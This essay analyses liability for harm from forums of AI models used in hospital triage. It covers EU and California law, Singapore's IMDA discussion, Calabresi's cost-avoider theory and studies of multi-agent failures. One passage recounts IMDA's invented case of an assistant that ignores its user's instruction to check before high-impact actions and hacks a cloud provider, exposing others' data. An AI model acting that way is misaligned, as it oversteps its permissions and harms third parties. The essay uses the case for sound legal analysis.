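No patient can rely on the new rules yet. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the legislation, *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Older forums remain under the 1985 directive, but a major update could bring one under the new rules because a substantial modification makes a new product.

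Member states may not make the main rules stricter or more lenient, but they decide how to calculate compensation and whether to include pain and suffering. They may also remove the defence for undiscoverable defects from particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. A country that did this for medical AI would bring its law closer to a convener default for forums that hospitals build themselves, although the patient would still have to show that the forum was defective.

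### European proposals that did not become law

Earlier, in October 2020, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to propose a regulation much closer to the convener default. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for the harm those systems caused. An operator could be the party that controlled the risks of using the system and benefited from it, or the party that continuously supplied its data and technical support. Operators would not have escaped liability by proving that they had been careful or that the AI had acted autonomously. Multiple operators would have been jointly and severally liable, with a right of recourse among themselves.

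The hospital group would almost certainly have been an operator of its forum. If lawmakers had listed medical triage as high-risk, a patient could have claimed without proving negligence, a defect or the role of any particular model. The proposal capped compensation for death or bodily injury at €2 million, well above the $500,000 cost of each injury in the hospital example. Operators would also have needed insurance. Operators of AI systems that weren't high-risk could have avoided liability by proving that they weren't at fault.

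In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, a court would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These rules would have helped a patient who could prove that a developer skipped its tests but couldn't prove that this affected the forum's decision. The patient would still have needed to prove that a particular defendant was at fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

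### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The ban was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Its example of a failed attempt was a Canadian case. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal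 rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

*Moffatt* supports the view that a convener can't avoid responsibility by claiming that the forum reached its own decision. But the facts were easy, because there was one airline with one chatbot, and everyone could read what the chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal also based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't hold that a company must pay for its AI's mistakes even when it has taken reasonable care.

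AB 316 has a similar limit, because it expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had worried that the bill might exclude such evidence, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify that it doesn't. So the hospital group can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still blame one developer's model. That developer can blame the other models or the hospital's voting rule, and the patient still has to prove a claim against at least one defendant.

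Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact. The wording seems broad enough to bar all of them from using it, since each developed, modified or used AI. The bigger problem is that the law only removes a defence, without creating a new duty to pay or relaxing the rules on causation.

American product liability law might offer another route. Its component parts doctrine distinguishes the company that assembles a product from the companies that supply its parts. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine fits chains of agents poorly because the supposed assembler never chose the parts. It fits a forum better, because the convener chose the models. But a court would still have to accept that the forum is a product and that a hospital using it on its own patients counts as a seller or manufacturer, and neither is certain. Ryan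 Calo, another law professor quoted by Axios, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

### Singapore's discussion of who should pay first

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contains a suggestion that is closer to the convener default than any law now in force. The paper reports discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

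The group worked through an invented case in which a woman called Alice asks her AI assistant to book a popular class as soon as booking opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before taking any high-impact action. The assistant can't open the file with her details because the cloud company storing it is doing maintenance. It reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks the cloud company. This exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

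The group found problems with a negligence claim at almost every stage. The companies behind the assistant may not have had a close enough relationship with the other customers to owe them a duty of care. Nobody could say exactly which safeguards were reasonable. The cause of the hack might lie in the model's training, the design of the assistant, Alice's instructions or some combination. The group also accepted that the hack could have happened even if every company had taken reasonable care.

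Some of these problems would be smaller for a triage forum. A hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care. The type of harm must generally have been foreseeable for a defendant to be liable, but the exact way it occurred need not have been. Any hospital can foresee that a patient may deteriorate while waiting, even if nobody imagined two models correcting the same blood test. It would still be difficult to prove carelessness and show that it caused the harm.

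The group then considered strict liability. Under one option, victims could claim against any of several defined parties, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Because the technical evidence might take a long time to resolve, the group suggested that the law could require one party, perhaps chosen for its financial strength or proximity, to compensate the victim first and seek contributions later.

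This is the same basic sequence as the convener default, but IMDA doesn't say who should pay first, and the group thought choosing would be complex. The paper also doesn't settle what happens when nobody else was at fault and so no contribution is available. Under the convener default, the convener would bear that loss. If IMDA's suggestion covered only losses that somebody else would eventually repay, it would do less for victims than the convener default.

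Participants disagreed about whether strict liability was suitable. Supporters thought it would compensate victims more effectively and encourage better safeguards. Critics worried that open-ended liability would discourage companies from using AI agents, that users would become careless, and that companies with good safeguards would be treated no better than those without them. Others replied that even a careful company knew its agents were unpredictable when it released them. Possible compromises included capping strict liability and limiting it to high-risk uses or consumer transactions. A majority thought existing common law might deal with many cases, although victims would face serious practical difficulties.

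The group also discussed *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about programs from two companies. A technical fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the programmer hadn't known about the mistake when writing the program. The case gives little guidance on an injury caused by AI models that persuaded one another, because those programs followed fixed rules and the dispute concerned a contract.

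### Three patients under each rule

The table shows who would probably bear the loss for three of the invented patients, assuming the nurse acted reasonably and nobody discovers the missing tests behind the careless update.

| Rule | Rare symptoms, everyone careful | Careless update by one developer | Double correction for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Patient | Patient | Patient, unless the hospital group's procedure was careless |
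| *Ybarra*, *Summers* and *Sindell* | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| AB 316 | Patient | Patient | Same as ordinary negligence |
| EU directive, forum built by the hospital group | Patient | Hospital group, perhaps with the developer | Hospital group |
| EU directive, forum bought from a vendor | Patient | Vendor, perhaps with the developer | Vendor |
| European Parliament's 2020 proposal, if triage were high-risk | Hospital group | Hospital group | Hospital group |
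| Convener default | Hospital group | Hospital group | Hospital group |

The entries for the EU directive are the least certain, because no court has yet decided what level of safety the public can expect from an AI triage system. If a court set that level high, it might treat almost any serious mistake as evidence of a defect, and the directive would then be very close to a convener default for forums built in-house. Many more patients would go uncompensated if the court instead compared the forum with an average nurse.

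The directive also gives a hospital group a reason to buy its forum rather than build it. A group that builds its own forum is strictly liable for defects, but if it buys an identical one, the vendor takes on that liability and the group is normally liable only for negligence, even though it uses the forum on the same patients and benefits in the same way. The convener default would remove this difference only if legislators defined the convener as the organisation that uses the forum, whoever built it.

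## Calabresi's test: the cheapest cost avoider

A legal system that leaves an untraceable loss with the patient has still chosen who pays. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) make this point about car accidents in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. An injured person gets nothing because the state has given the driver a right not to pay, and would stop the victim's friends from taking the money by force. So legislators can't avoid choosing between the patient, the hospital group and the developers, and they need a principle for doing so.

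Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, set out an influential economic principle in his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He was writing about accidents in general, such as car crashes. Applying his ideas to a forum of AI models extends them, and parts of the theory fit a forum badly.

### The costs Calabresi wanted to reduce

Calabresi treated it as obvious that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, scholars had thought that the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that who pays also affects how people behave. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, thinks the change went deeper, because lawyers used to ask whether one particular person should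 compensate another, while Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents as a whole.

On this view, some accidents aren't worth preventing. In the hospital example, the independent check lowers the yearly total from $1,000,000 to $700,000, including its own cost. If the check cost $600,000, it would raise the total to $1,100,000, and Calabresi's principle would count against running it, even though it would prevent one serious injury a year. Calabresi and Melamed count losses that are hard to price, such as the loss of a leg, among the costs of accidents, so the $500,000 for each injury would have to cover suffering as well as medical bills.

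Calabresi called accidents and the effort to avoid them *primary costs*. He called the burden of bearing a loss a *secondary cost*, which depends on who bears the loss. A $500,000 loss could ruin a patient, while a hospital group can insure against it or spread it over thousands of bills.

Posner rejects this second category. When an insurer pays an injured patient, the payment transfers money without making society poorer, so he counts only the insurer's charge for arranging the cover as a cost. He also points out that disability benefits and charity care already protect many victims. His argument is weaker for an uninsured patient who loses a home. Coleman reads the concern partly as one about fairness, since the victims of accidents that weren't worth preventing, such as the patient with the rare symptoms, would otherwise bear the losses from a policy that benefits everyone.

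*Tertiary costs* are the costs of running the system, including courts, lawyers and experts. For forums they could be high, because tracing an injury may take hundreds of reruns. The convener default would save that expense only if the parties didn't argue about whether the harm was traceable, and a convener facing a $500,000 payment would often have good reason to argue.

### How the test differs from negligence

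The *cheapest cost avoider* is the party that can most cheaply reduce the sum of accident costs and prevention costs, whether or not it was negligent.

Economists usually define negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that had broken loose. As Posner quotes it, liability depends on whether

B < P × L

where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that removes only part of the risk, the comparison is between its cost and the expected harm it prevents. The hospital group would therefore be negligent if it skipped the $200,000 check, which prevents $500,000 of harm. But a patient would have to prove those figures, and for a real forum nobody may know them.

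Now suppose the check cost $600,000. Skipping it wouldn't be negligent, so under a negligence rule the patients would bear the loss. Under Calabresi's approach, the hospital group might still have to pay if it is the party best able to reduce the total cost. It would then skip the check and pay out $1,000,000 a year, which would give it a strong reason to look for a cheaper check. It would have no such reason under a negligence rule, because it would owe nothing.

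Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a question for courts. A court should ask which party is best placed to weigh accident costs against avoidance costs "and to act on that decision once it is made" (quoted in Pardolesi and Tassone, *Guido Calabresi on Torts*). The court doesn't weigh those costs itself or decide whether anyone should have prevented the accident. Pardolesi and Tassone see the saving in administrative costs as the core of Calabresi's message.

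The test combines knowledge with the power to act, and one party may not have both. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) mentions that Gilles treats being best suited to do the analysis and being best suited to act on it as separate standards. In a forum, a developer may know what retraining would cost and which errors it would remove, but only the hospital group can decide that the forum shouldn't handle chest pain.

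Some courts have used this reasoning. Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 judgment from Venice about a girl who fell against a glass wall in a school gym. The court held the education authorities liable, reasoning that the cost should fall on whoever could best control the risk and invest in precautions. It added that they could also insure. But the court had already found them negligent, partly because they began using unbreakable glass only after the accident. Ordinary law would therefore have reached the same result without the economic argument, so the case is weak evidence that courts would apply the test to a defendant who had been careful.

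### Coase and the best briber

A legislature may not know who the cheapest cost avoider is, or may guess wrong. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most cheaply correct the mistake by paying the true cheapest avoider to act. Calabresi calls this party the *best briber*, though the "bribe" is a legitimate payment, such as a higher price for a safer model.

The idea builds on Coase's argument that, if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient outcome wherever the law first placed a loss. Suppose the patients bear the loss from all five forums. Retraining costs $300,000 and would save them $1,000,000, so they could pay the developer to do it and still be better off. Calabresi and Melamed accept this reasoning but call it a tautology. Bargaining costs nothing only if everyone has perfect knowledge and nobody holds out or freeloads, and no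 one thinks real bargaining is like that.

The patients, for example, would each gain about $20 per triage decision from retraining. But people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain won't join 50,000 others in offering a developer $20 each. Even if someone organised a collection, each patient would do best by letting the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed compare this to a person who refuses a smallpox vaccination because nearly everyone else has had one.

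A hospital group has a much better chance, since it already does business with the developers. But retraining would cost $300,000 and save a single group only $200,000, so the group would need at least one other to share the bill. Each group would also prefer that the others paid. We can't tell from the theory how often conveners could in fact get developers to improve their models.

Calabresi and Melamed also acknowledge that bargaining may fail so badly that a government does better by ordering the precaution directly. Officials would then need to know both what the activity is worth and what it costs, which is often very hard to find out.

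### Who has a reason to do less

Besides taking precautions, the hospital group could prevent accidents by sending fewer patients through its forum. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) separates *care level*, how carefully people do something, from *activity level*, how much of it they do. For example, a driver can reduce accidents by driving slowly (care) or by driving less (activity).

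Courts usually consider how carefully someone acted and ignore whether the activity was worth doing at all. For example, they can decide whether a driver was speeding, but they rarely ask whether the trip was necessary. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so they have no financial reason to skip a pointless trip.

Shavell's model starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The injurer chooses care *x* and activity *y*. The activity is worth *a(x, y)* to the injurer after the cost of care, and each unit of it causes an expected loss of *l(x)*. The value to society is

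W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

A strictly liable injurer pays for every accident, so its payoff is W and it chooses the best level of both care and activity. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing for accidents, so its payoff leaves out the second term of W. It therefore takes due care but does too much of the activity. Shavell assumes that courts judge care correctly, that the legal system costs nothing to run and that everyone is risk-neutral.

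When victims can also affect the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives. Drivers would choose the right mileage only if they bore the whole loss, and the same is true of pedestrians deciding how far to walk, but they can't both bear all of it. Only the party that bears the residual loss has a reason to limit its activity. Shavell describes choosing between strict liability and negligence as choosing "the lesser of two evils", and would decide by asking whose activity it matters more to reduce.

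In the hospital example, Shavell's result favours the convener default if the most important decision is how many or which patients the forum should triage. The hospital group would have a reason to send unusual cases straight to a doctor, while the developers would have no similar reason to limit how many forums they supply. The result also depends on the payer considering the activity's full value. Much of the forum's value goes to patients, so a hospital group that bore the whole loss might use the forum too little.

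Shavell's argument is about accidents that happen despite due care, but it also helps with carelessness that nobody can prove, such as the developer's skipped tests. Carbonara and colleagues note that economists sometimes use "activity level" for any precaution that courts leave out when they judge negligence. If a court can't see whether a developer ran its tests, the threat of a negligence claim gives the developer little reason to run them. A developer that bears some of the residual loss has a reason to run them anyway. The convener default gives the hospital group the same kind of reason to take precautions that courts can't see, but it gives the developers none unless they have agreed to reimburse the group.

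### Dividing the loss

If placing the whole loss on one party leaves the others with no reason to hold back, splitting it may do better. Carbonara and colleagues test this with a model of one injurer and one victim who have both taken due care. The injurer bears a share σ of the residual loss and the victim bears the rest. Strict liability corresponds to σ = 1 and negligence to σ = 0. In slightly shortened notation, the payoffs are

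Injurer: w(z) − σ × q(z, u) × L

Victim: b(u) − (1 − σ) × q(z, u) × L

Here *z* and *u* are the two activity levels, *w* and *b* are what the activities are worth to each party after the cost of due care, *q* is the probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss. The lawmaker first chooses σ, and the parties then choose their activity levels. Each increases its activity until one more unit would add as much to its share of the expected loss as to its own benefit. Ideally each would count the whole loss, but they cannot both do so because their shares add up to only 1.

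Sharing the loss can reduce waste. Suppose that the two activities are equally risky and that each extra unit of either is worth steadily less than the one before. The waste from doing too much then grows with the square of the share of the loss that a party ignores. If one party bears the whole loss, the other ignores all of it, and the waste is 1² = 1. If they split it equally, the waste is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Sharing halves the waste because little is lost by giving up the least valuable units of each activity. If the injurer's activity is three times as risky as the victim's, the injurer's best share by the same arithmetic is 90%, which is nearly strict liability.

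Carbonara and colleagues break Calabresi's principle into six factors and work out which rule each favours when everything else is equal.

| Factor | Injurer bears all | They share | Victim bears all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least risk producer | Injurer's activity is much riskier | Similar risk | Victim's activity is much riskier |
| Cheapest activity avoider | Victim's activity is much more valuable | Similar value | Injurer's activity is much more valuable |
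| Cheapest risk avoider (the two factors above combined) | Victim's activity is safer and more valuable | One activity is more valuable but riskier | Injurer's activity is safer and more valuable |
| Best mix of activities | The activities are worse together | Mixing them lowers the risk | The activities are worse together |
| Best scale of activities | Victim's returns increase with scale | Both have decreasing returns | Injurer's returns increase with scale |
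| Best risk bearer | Only the victim is averse to risk | Both are averse to risk | Only the injurer is averse to risk |

The factors often conflict. Carbonara and colleagues give the example of a truck that hits a car although both drivers were careful. If the truck's trip is more valuable but also more dangerous, its value is a reason to spare the truck driver and its danger is a reason to make the driver pay. They recommend sharing the loss in such cases, and suggest that sharing is the best rule in many accidents and perhaps most. They also recommend it when courts lack the information to identify the cheapest cost avoider.

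The main exception is *superadditive risk*, where two activities are more dangerous together than apart, as when pedestrians and cyclists use the same trail. It may then be better to put the whole loss on one side, so that that side cuts back sharply and the two activities separate. When mixing activities lowers the risk (*subadditive risk*), sharing the loss is always the more efficient rule in the model, other things being equal.

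A forum can involve both kinds of risk. In the kidney example, the danger came from the combination. But models can also catch one another's errors, as they presumably did in the ophthalmology councils of Misaghi and colleagues. The model of Carbonara and colleagues gives no way to tell which effect is larger in a given forum. If the danger does come from the combination, their result supports having a single payer but doesn't show that it should be the convener, though the convener chose the combination.

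Applying this model to a convener and several developers extends it in other ways too. In the model, the victim bears part of the loss by going partly uncompensated. The convener default compensates the patient fully, so only the companies would share the loss. With more companies, each also bears a smaller share. Under the same simple assumptions as before, equal sharing among a convener and three developers removes only a quarter of the waste that comes from making one of them pay everything, compared with half with two parties. The extra cost of collecting from four companies could easily use up the gain.

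If losses are shared, a developer that skipped its tests without anyone finding out would pay the same share as the developers that ran theirs. Economists used to object that sharing a loss makes everyone less careful. Carbonara and colleagues reply that it needn't, because the loss is shared only between parties that met the standard of care, and a party that falls short loses that protection. This works only if courts can identify the careless party.

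### When nobody knows who should act

Posner complains that Calabresi never explained how to use statistics to find the cheapest cost avoiders. Coleman adds that the best avoider may not be a party to the lawsuit. A patient might sue the hospital group and three developers when the company that supplied the patient-records software could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

The convener default partly avoids this difficulty, because a legislature would choose the payer once for all forums, and courts wouldn't have to search for the best avoider in each case. That fits Calabresi's own proposal, which Pardolesi and Tassone describe as strict liability rules that would pick the right party "on a statistical basis". But a wrong choice would affect every forum the rule covers. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by Rizzo, also favours simple rules. It lists the "cheaper-cost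 avoider" among the elusive problems that courts face, and reports Rizzo's view that strict liability is better than negligence because it adds certainty. However, a fixed rule that made developers pay would also add certainty.

Uncertainty about who should act can also change behaviour before an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision that either driver could avoid by slowing down. If the law holds liable the party with the lower cost of prevention, but neither knows the other's costs, a party that takes care lowers the expected liability of both while bearing the full cost of the precaution. Each therefore has some reason to leave it to the other, and both take too little care. Fines avoid this problem because they punish carelessness whether or not an accident follows.

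The opposite response may be better when precautions take little time or money. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, argues that in such cases, when nobody can be sure who should act, it is efficient for people to take more care than usual, as defensive drivers do. Duplication wastes only a few seconds when two hospital staff glance at the same ECG, but it wastes $300,000 when two companies each spend that much to remove the same fault.

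With a fixed payer, the hospital group would know in advance that it must pay for untraceable harm, so it couldn't hope that a court would pick a developer instead. The developers would know that too, and could take less care even where they were the cheaper avoiders.

### When both parties should act

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa use "least-cost avoidance" for cases in which only one party should take care. Cirace discusses *joint care*, where the efficient solution requires precautions from both parties. The hospital example involves joint care. The table assumes that all five hospital groups can run the independent check on the same terms, and that the check halves the harm remaining after retraining.

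| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Yearly total, five forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Retraining only | $300,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,300,000 |
| Checks only | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Both | $1,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,300,000 |

Each precaution is worth its cost whether or not the other is in place, so there is no single cheapest cost avoider. If only the party that pays for the harm takes precautions, the total cost is $3,500,000 when the hospital groups pay and $4,300,000 when the developer pays. A court that insisted on finding a single cheapest cost avoider could easily choose the developer by mistake, because retraining costs 30 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, compared with 40 cents for the checks.

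This depends on how much the two precautions overlap. If the checks would have caught every injury that retraining prevents, retraining would add $300,000 in cost and no benefit, and only the hospital groups should act. Retraining is worth adding if the checks would have missed more than 30% of those injuries. The table assumes they would have missed half.

To reach the lowest total, whoever pays for the harm must get the other side to act as well, so the choice again depends on who is the best briber. The developer would find bargaining easier. If it bore the loss, it could offer each hospital group slightly more than $200,000 to run a check that saves $400,000, and each of the five deals would be worth making on its own, provided that the developer could verify the checks. If the hospital groups bore the loss and were already running their checks, retraining would save each of them only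 $100,000, so at least four would have to split the cost for them all to come out ahead. The convener default therefore comes within $200,000 of the lowest total without any bargaining, but the hospital groups would find the remaining bargain harder to arrange.

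## Is the convener the cheapest cost avoider?

No author seems to have argued that a forum's convener is the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can most cheaply reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A supporter of the convener default would have to carry the argument over from Calabresi's general theory. It needs four premises:

1. Untraceable harm depends heavily on the forum's design.
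2. The convener controls that design.
3. The convener can judge the forum's risks well enough to act on them.
4. No other party can prevent the harm more cheaply.

In the closest published argument about AI, Gabison and Xian favour a different payer. They think least-cost avoidance supports strict liability for the companies that provide AI agents, because users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent or to change the agent if they do. But their examples of users include a traveller with a booking agent and a radiologist with a program that reads scans. An organisation that designs a procedure for three models has many more ways to prevent harm than those users do.

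### What the convener can change

The hospital group could change its forum in at least seven ways without altering any of the models. Each change could have prevented one of the hypothetical injuries.

| Lever | Injury it could have prevented | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | Careless update: pick developers that publish their test results | Few developers publish much |
| Order of speaking | Careless update: have each model commit to an answer before reading the others | Models can't build on one another's findings |
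| Shared information | Kidney disease: give every model the original blood test | Somebody has to foresee the problem |
| Voting rule | Missed ECG sign: move a patient up if any one model asks for it | More false alarms |
| Independent check | Misread potassium: compare the recommendation with the file | Costs $200,000 a year |
| Human sign-off | Misread potassium: show the nurse the test results too | Takes up nurses' time |
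| Decisions kept out of the forum | Rare symptoms: send unusual patients straight to a doctor | Takes up doctors' time |

The hospital group controls all seven because it wrote its own procedure. A group that bought a finished forum might control only the human sign-off and the choice of patients, while the vendor controlled the rest. The vendor could also fix a bad voting rule once for all its customers, so it might well be the cheaper cost avoider. The second premise is therefore true of conveners that build their own forums and only partly true of those that buy them.

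Developers influence the discussion too, even in a forum that the hospital group built. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) separates the two kinds of influence in a mathematical model of how an error spreads through a team of agents. At first, the error spreads if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β measures how readily an agent adopts another agent's error, δ measures how readily agents drop it, and A records which agents are connected. The *spectral radius* of A, ρ(A), grows as the connections become denser. The model's fitted curves closely followed the spread of errors in experiments with four layouts.

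In a forum, the convener chooses A, while β depends largely on how the developers trained their models. If three models all read one another, ρ(A) is 2. If two of them exchange messages only with the third, ρ(A) falls to about 1.4. This slows the spread as much as cutting β by 29% for all three models, which would require work by three developers. But some of the fitted values of δ were close to zero, and when δ is that low, changing which models exchange messages slows an error without stopping it.

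### How much the design matters

Experiments confirm that the same models can do much better or worse depending on how they are arranged. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and planning in Minecraft. The models worked alone or in one of four kinds of team, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On the financial tasks, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On the planning tasks, single agents scored 56.8% and every kind of team did worse, with teams whose members worked separately and had nobody comparing their answers scoring 17.0%.

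Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks. The most robust finding was that extra agents tend to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A convener can use this result without changing any model, by giving easier decisions to one model instead of a forum. That would also make it easier to tell which model had caused an injury.

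Kim and colleagues also tried to predict scores across all the tasks. A statistical model that used only the ability of the AI models, the number of tools and the number of agents predicted about 36.0% of the variation. Adding a single agent's performance on the task and detailed measures of how the agents worked together raised this to only 37.3%. This small gain is probably weak evidence against the first premise, because an arrangement that helps with one task can hurt with another, and general measures of teamwork would miss this. If so, a convener such as a hospital has an advantage, because it knows more about triage than a developer that sells the same model to banks and airlines.

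Cross-checking had a clearer effect on factual errors. Teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average than single agents, while teams without such checks made 4.6% more. Yet teams with a coordinator completed 46.3% of tasks overall and single agents completed 46.6%, so fewer factual errors didn't lead to more successes. The paper's figures for error growth, 17.2-fold without coordination and 4.4-fold with a coordinator, measure extra computing work caused by coordination failures. Failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

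How the agents in a forum communicate may determine how the forum fails. *Disparity Laundering* found that the pattern of communication affected the racial gap in AI triage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes individual cases in which agents had to estimate a probability. In one, the agents criticised one another's answers and abandoned a correct minority view. In another, they worked in sequence, and the later agents settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

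*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 200 records from seven systems of AI agents, several of them built to write software. It identifies 14 types of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions or repeats a step |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent doesn't ask for clarification or ignores another's input |
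| Checking of the result | 21.30% | The team stops too early or checks its work incorrectly |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger collection of 1,642 records, which an AI model labelled using the same 14 types.

A failure's category doesn't show who could have prevented it most cheaply, so the 41.77% doesn't measure the convener's share of the blame. When an agent disobeys its instructions, the convener could reword them or add a check, and the developer could train the model to follow instructions better. The data don't include the cost of any of these remedies.

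Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone won't eliminate these failures, just as organisations of capable people can fail if they are badly structured. In their case studies, they gave agents clearer roles and changed how the teams worked. One software-writing system improved by a reported 15.6%, although it still wasn't reliable.

The percentages may also differ for decision forums. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems Cemri and colleagues studied had a shared coordinator and workspace. Some of the failures, such as repeating a step or losing the history of the conversation, don't arise when each agent keeps its own record of the task, as models from rival developers might.

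None of these studies separated traceable from untraceable failures, so their evidence for the first premise is indirect. The forum's design should matter more for untraceable harm than for failures in general, because untraceable harm excludes mistakes that investigators can trace to one model. Mistakes that several models share are an exception, since they may have been present in the models before the forum met.

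### What the convener can't see

The objection to the third premise is that a convener knows too little about the models to judge their risks. The hospital group exchanges text with each model through an interface, but it can't examine the training data or see most of the safety tests. Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that people outside the leading companies have limited information about how those companies design and test their systems.

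Developers also became less open in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, reports an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more, so a convener could learn more by choosing these developers, but it would have fewer models to choose from.

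Whatever the convener does learn may soon be out of date. Sardianos and colleagues warned that a developer may change a model without announcing it. Developers also withdraw models. Kim and colleagues had to run two of their six sets of tasks without one of their nine models because Anthropic retired it during the study. If each of three developers updated its model four times a year, the hospital group's forum would change 12 times a year, perhaps without the group's knowledge.

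Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several question sets, the largest covering 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and this was more common among more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connected the two. A convener that picked this pair for variety would have gained almost none.

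Shared mistakes can remove much of the benefit of a forum. Suppose that three models are each wrong about 10% of patients and that the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of patients. If half of each model's mistakes are shared by all three, the figure rises to about 5.8%. If they all make exactly the same mistakes, it is 10%, and the forum is no safer than a single model.

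*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even worse result for voting. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Deliberation can do better than voting, and the ophthalmology councils of Misaghi and colleagues gave far fewer potentially harmful answers than their members did on average. But the convener can't assume its own forum will work as well.

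Combining models from different developers has also had inconsistent results. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams on web research, each combining different models from the same company or from different ones. With a coordinator, these mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of only strong models. Without one, they gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

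Finally, the forum may reach a wrong decision without any sign that it is wrong. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without an error message.

### What testing can and can't find

The best reply to this objection is that a convener can test what a model does without seeing how it works. Researchers found the resemblance between the Google and Writer models from the models' answers alone. The hospital group could test models on past patients whose outcomes it knows and reject any pair that tends to fail on the same patients.

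The convener can also test the whole forum, which a developer can't do unless it knows the other members, the rules and the kinds of patients involved. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that interaction can make an agent's existing failures more or less common and can create new ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the system. A developer could therefore test its own model very well and still miss the double correction in the kidney example.

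Calabresi's approach looks for the party best placed to weigh the costs, who doesn't need perfect knowledge. Developers have limited insight too. Kolt described efforts to understand the inner workings of language models as in their infancy, with most reverse-engineering done on models much smaller than commercial ones. Conveners may also be able to predict which design will suit their task. Kim and colleagues used measurable features of the task and the models to correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the test combinations they had set aside.

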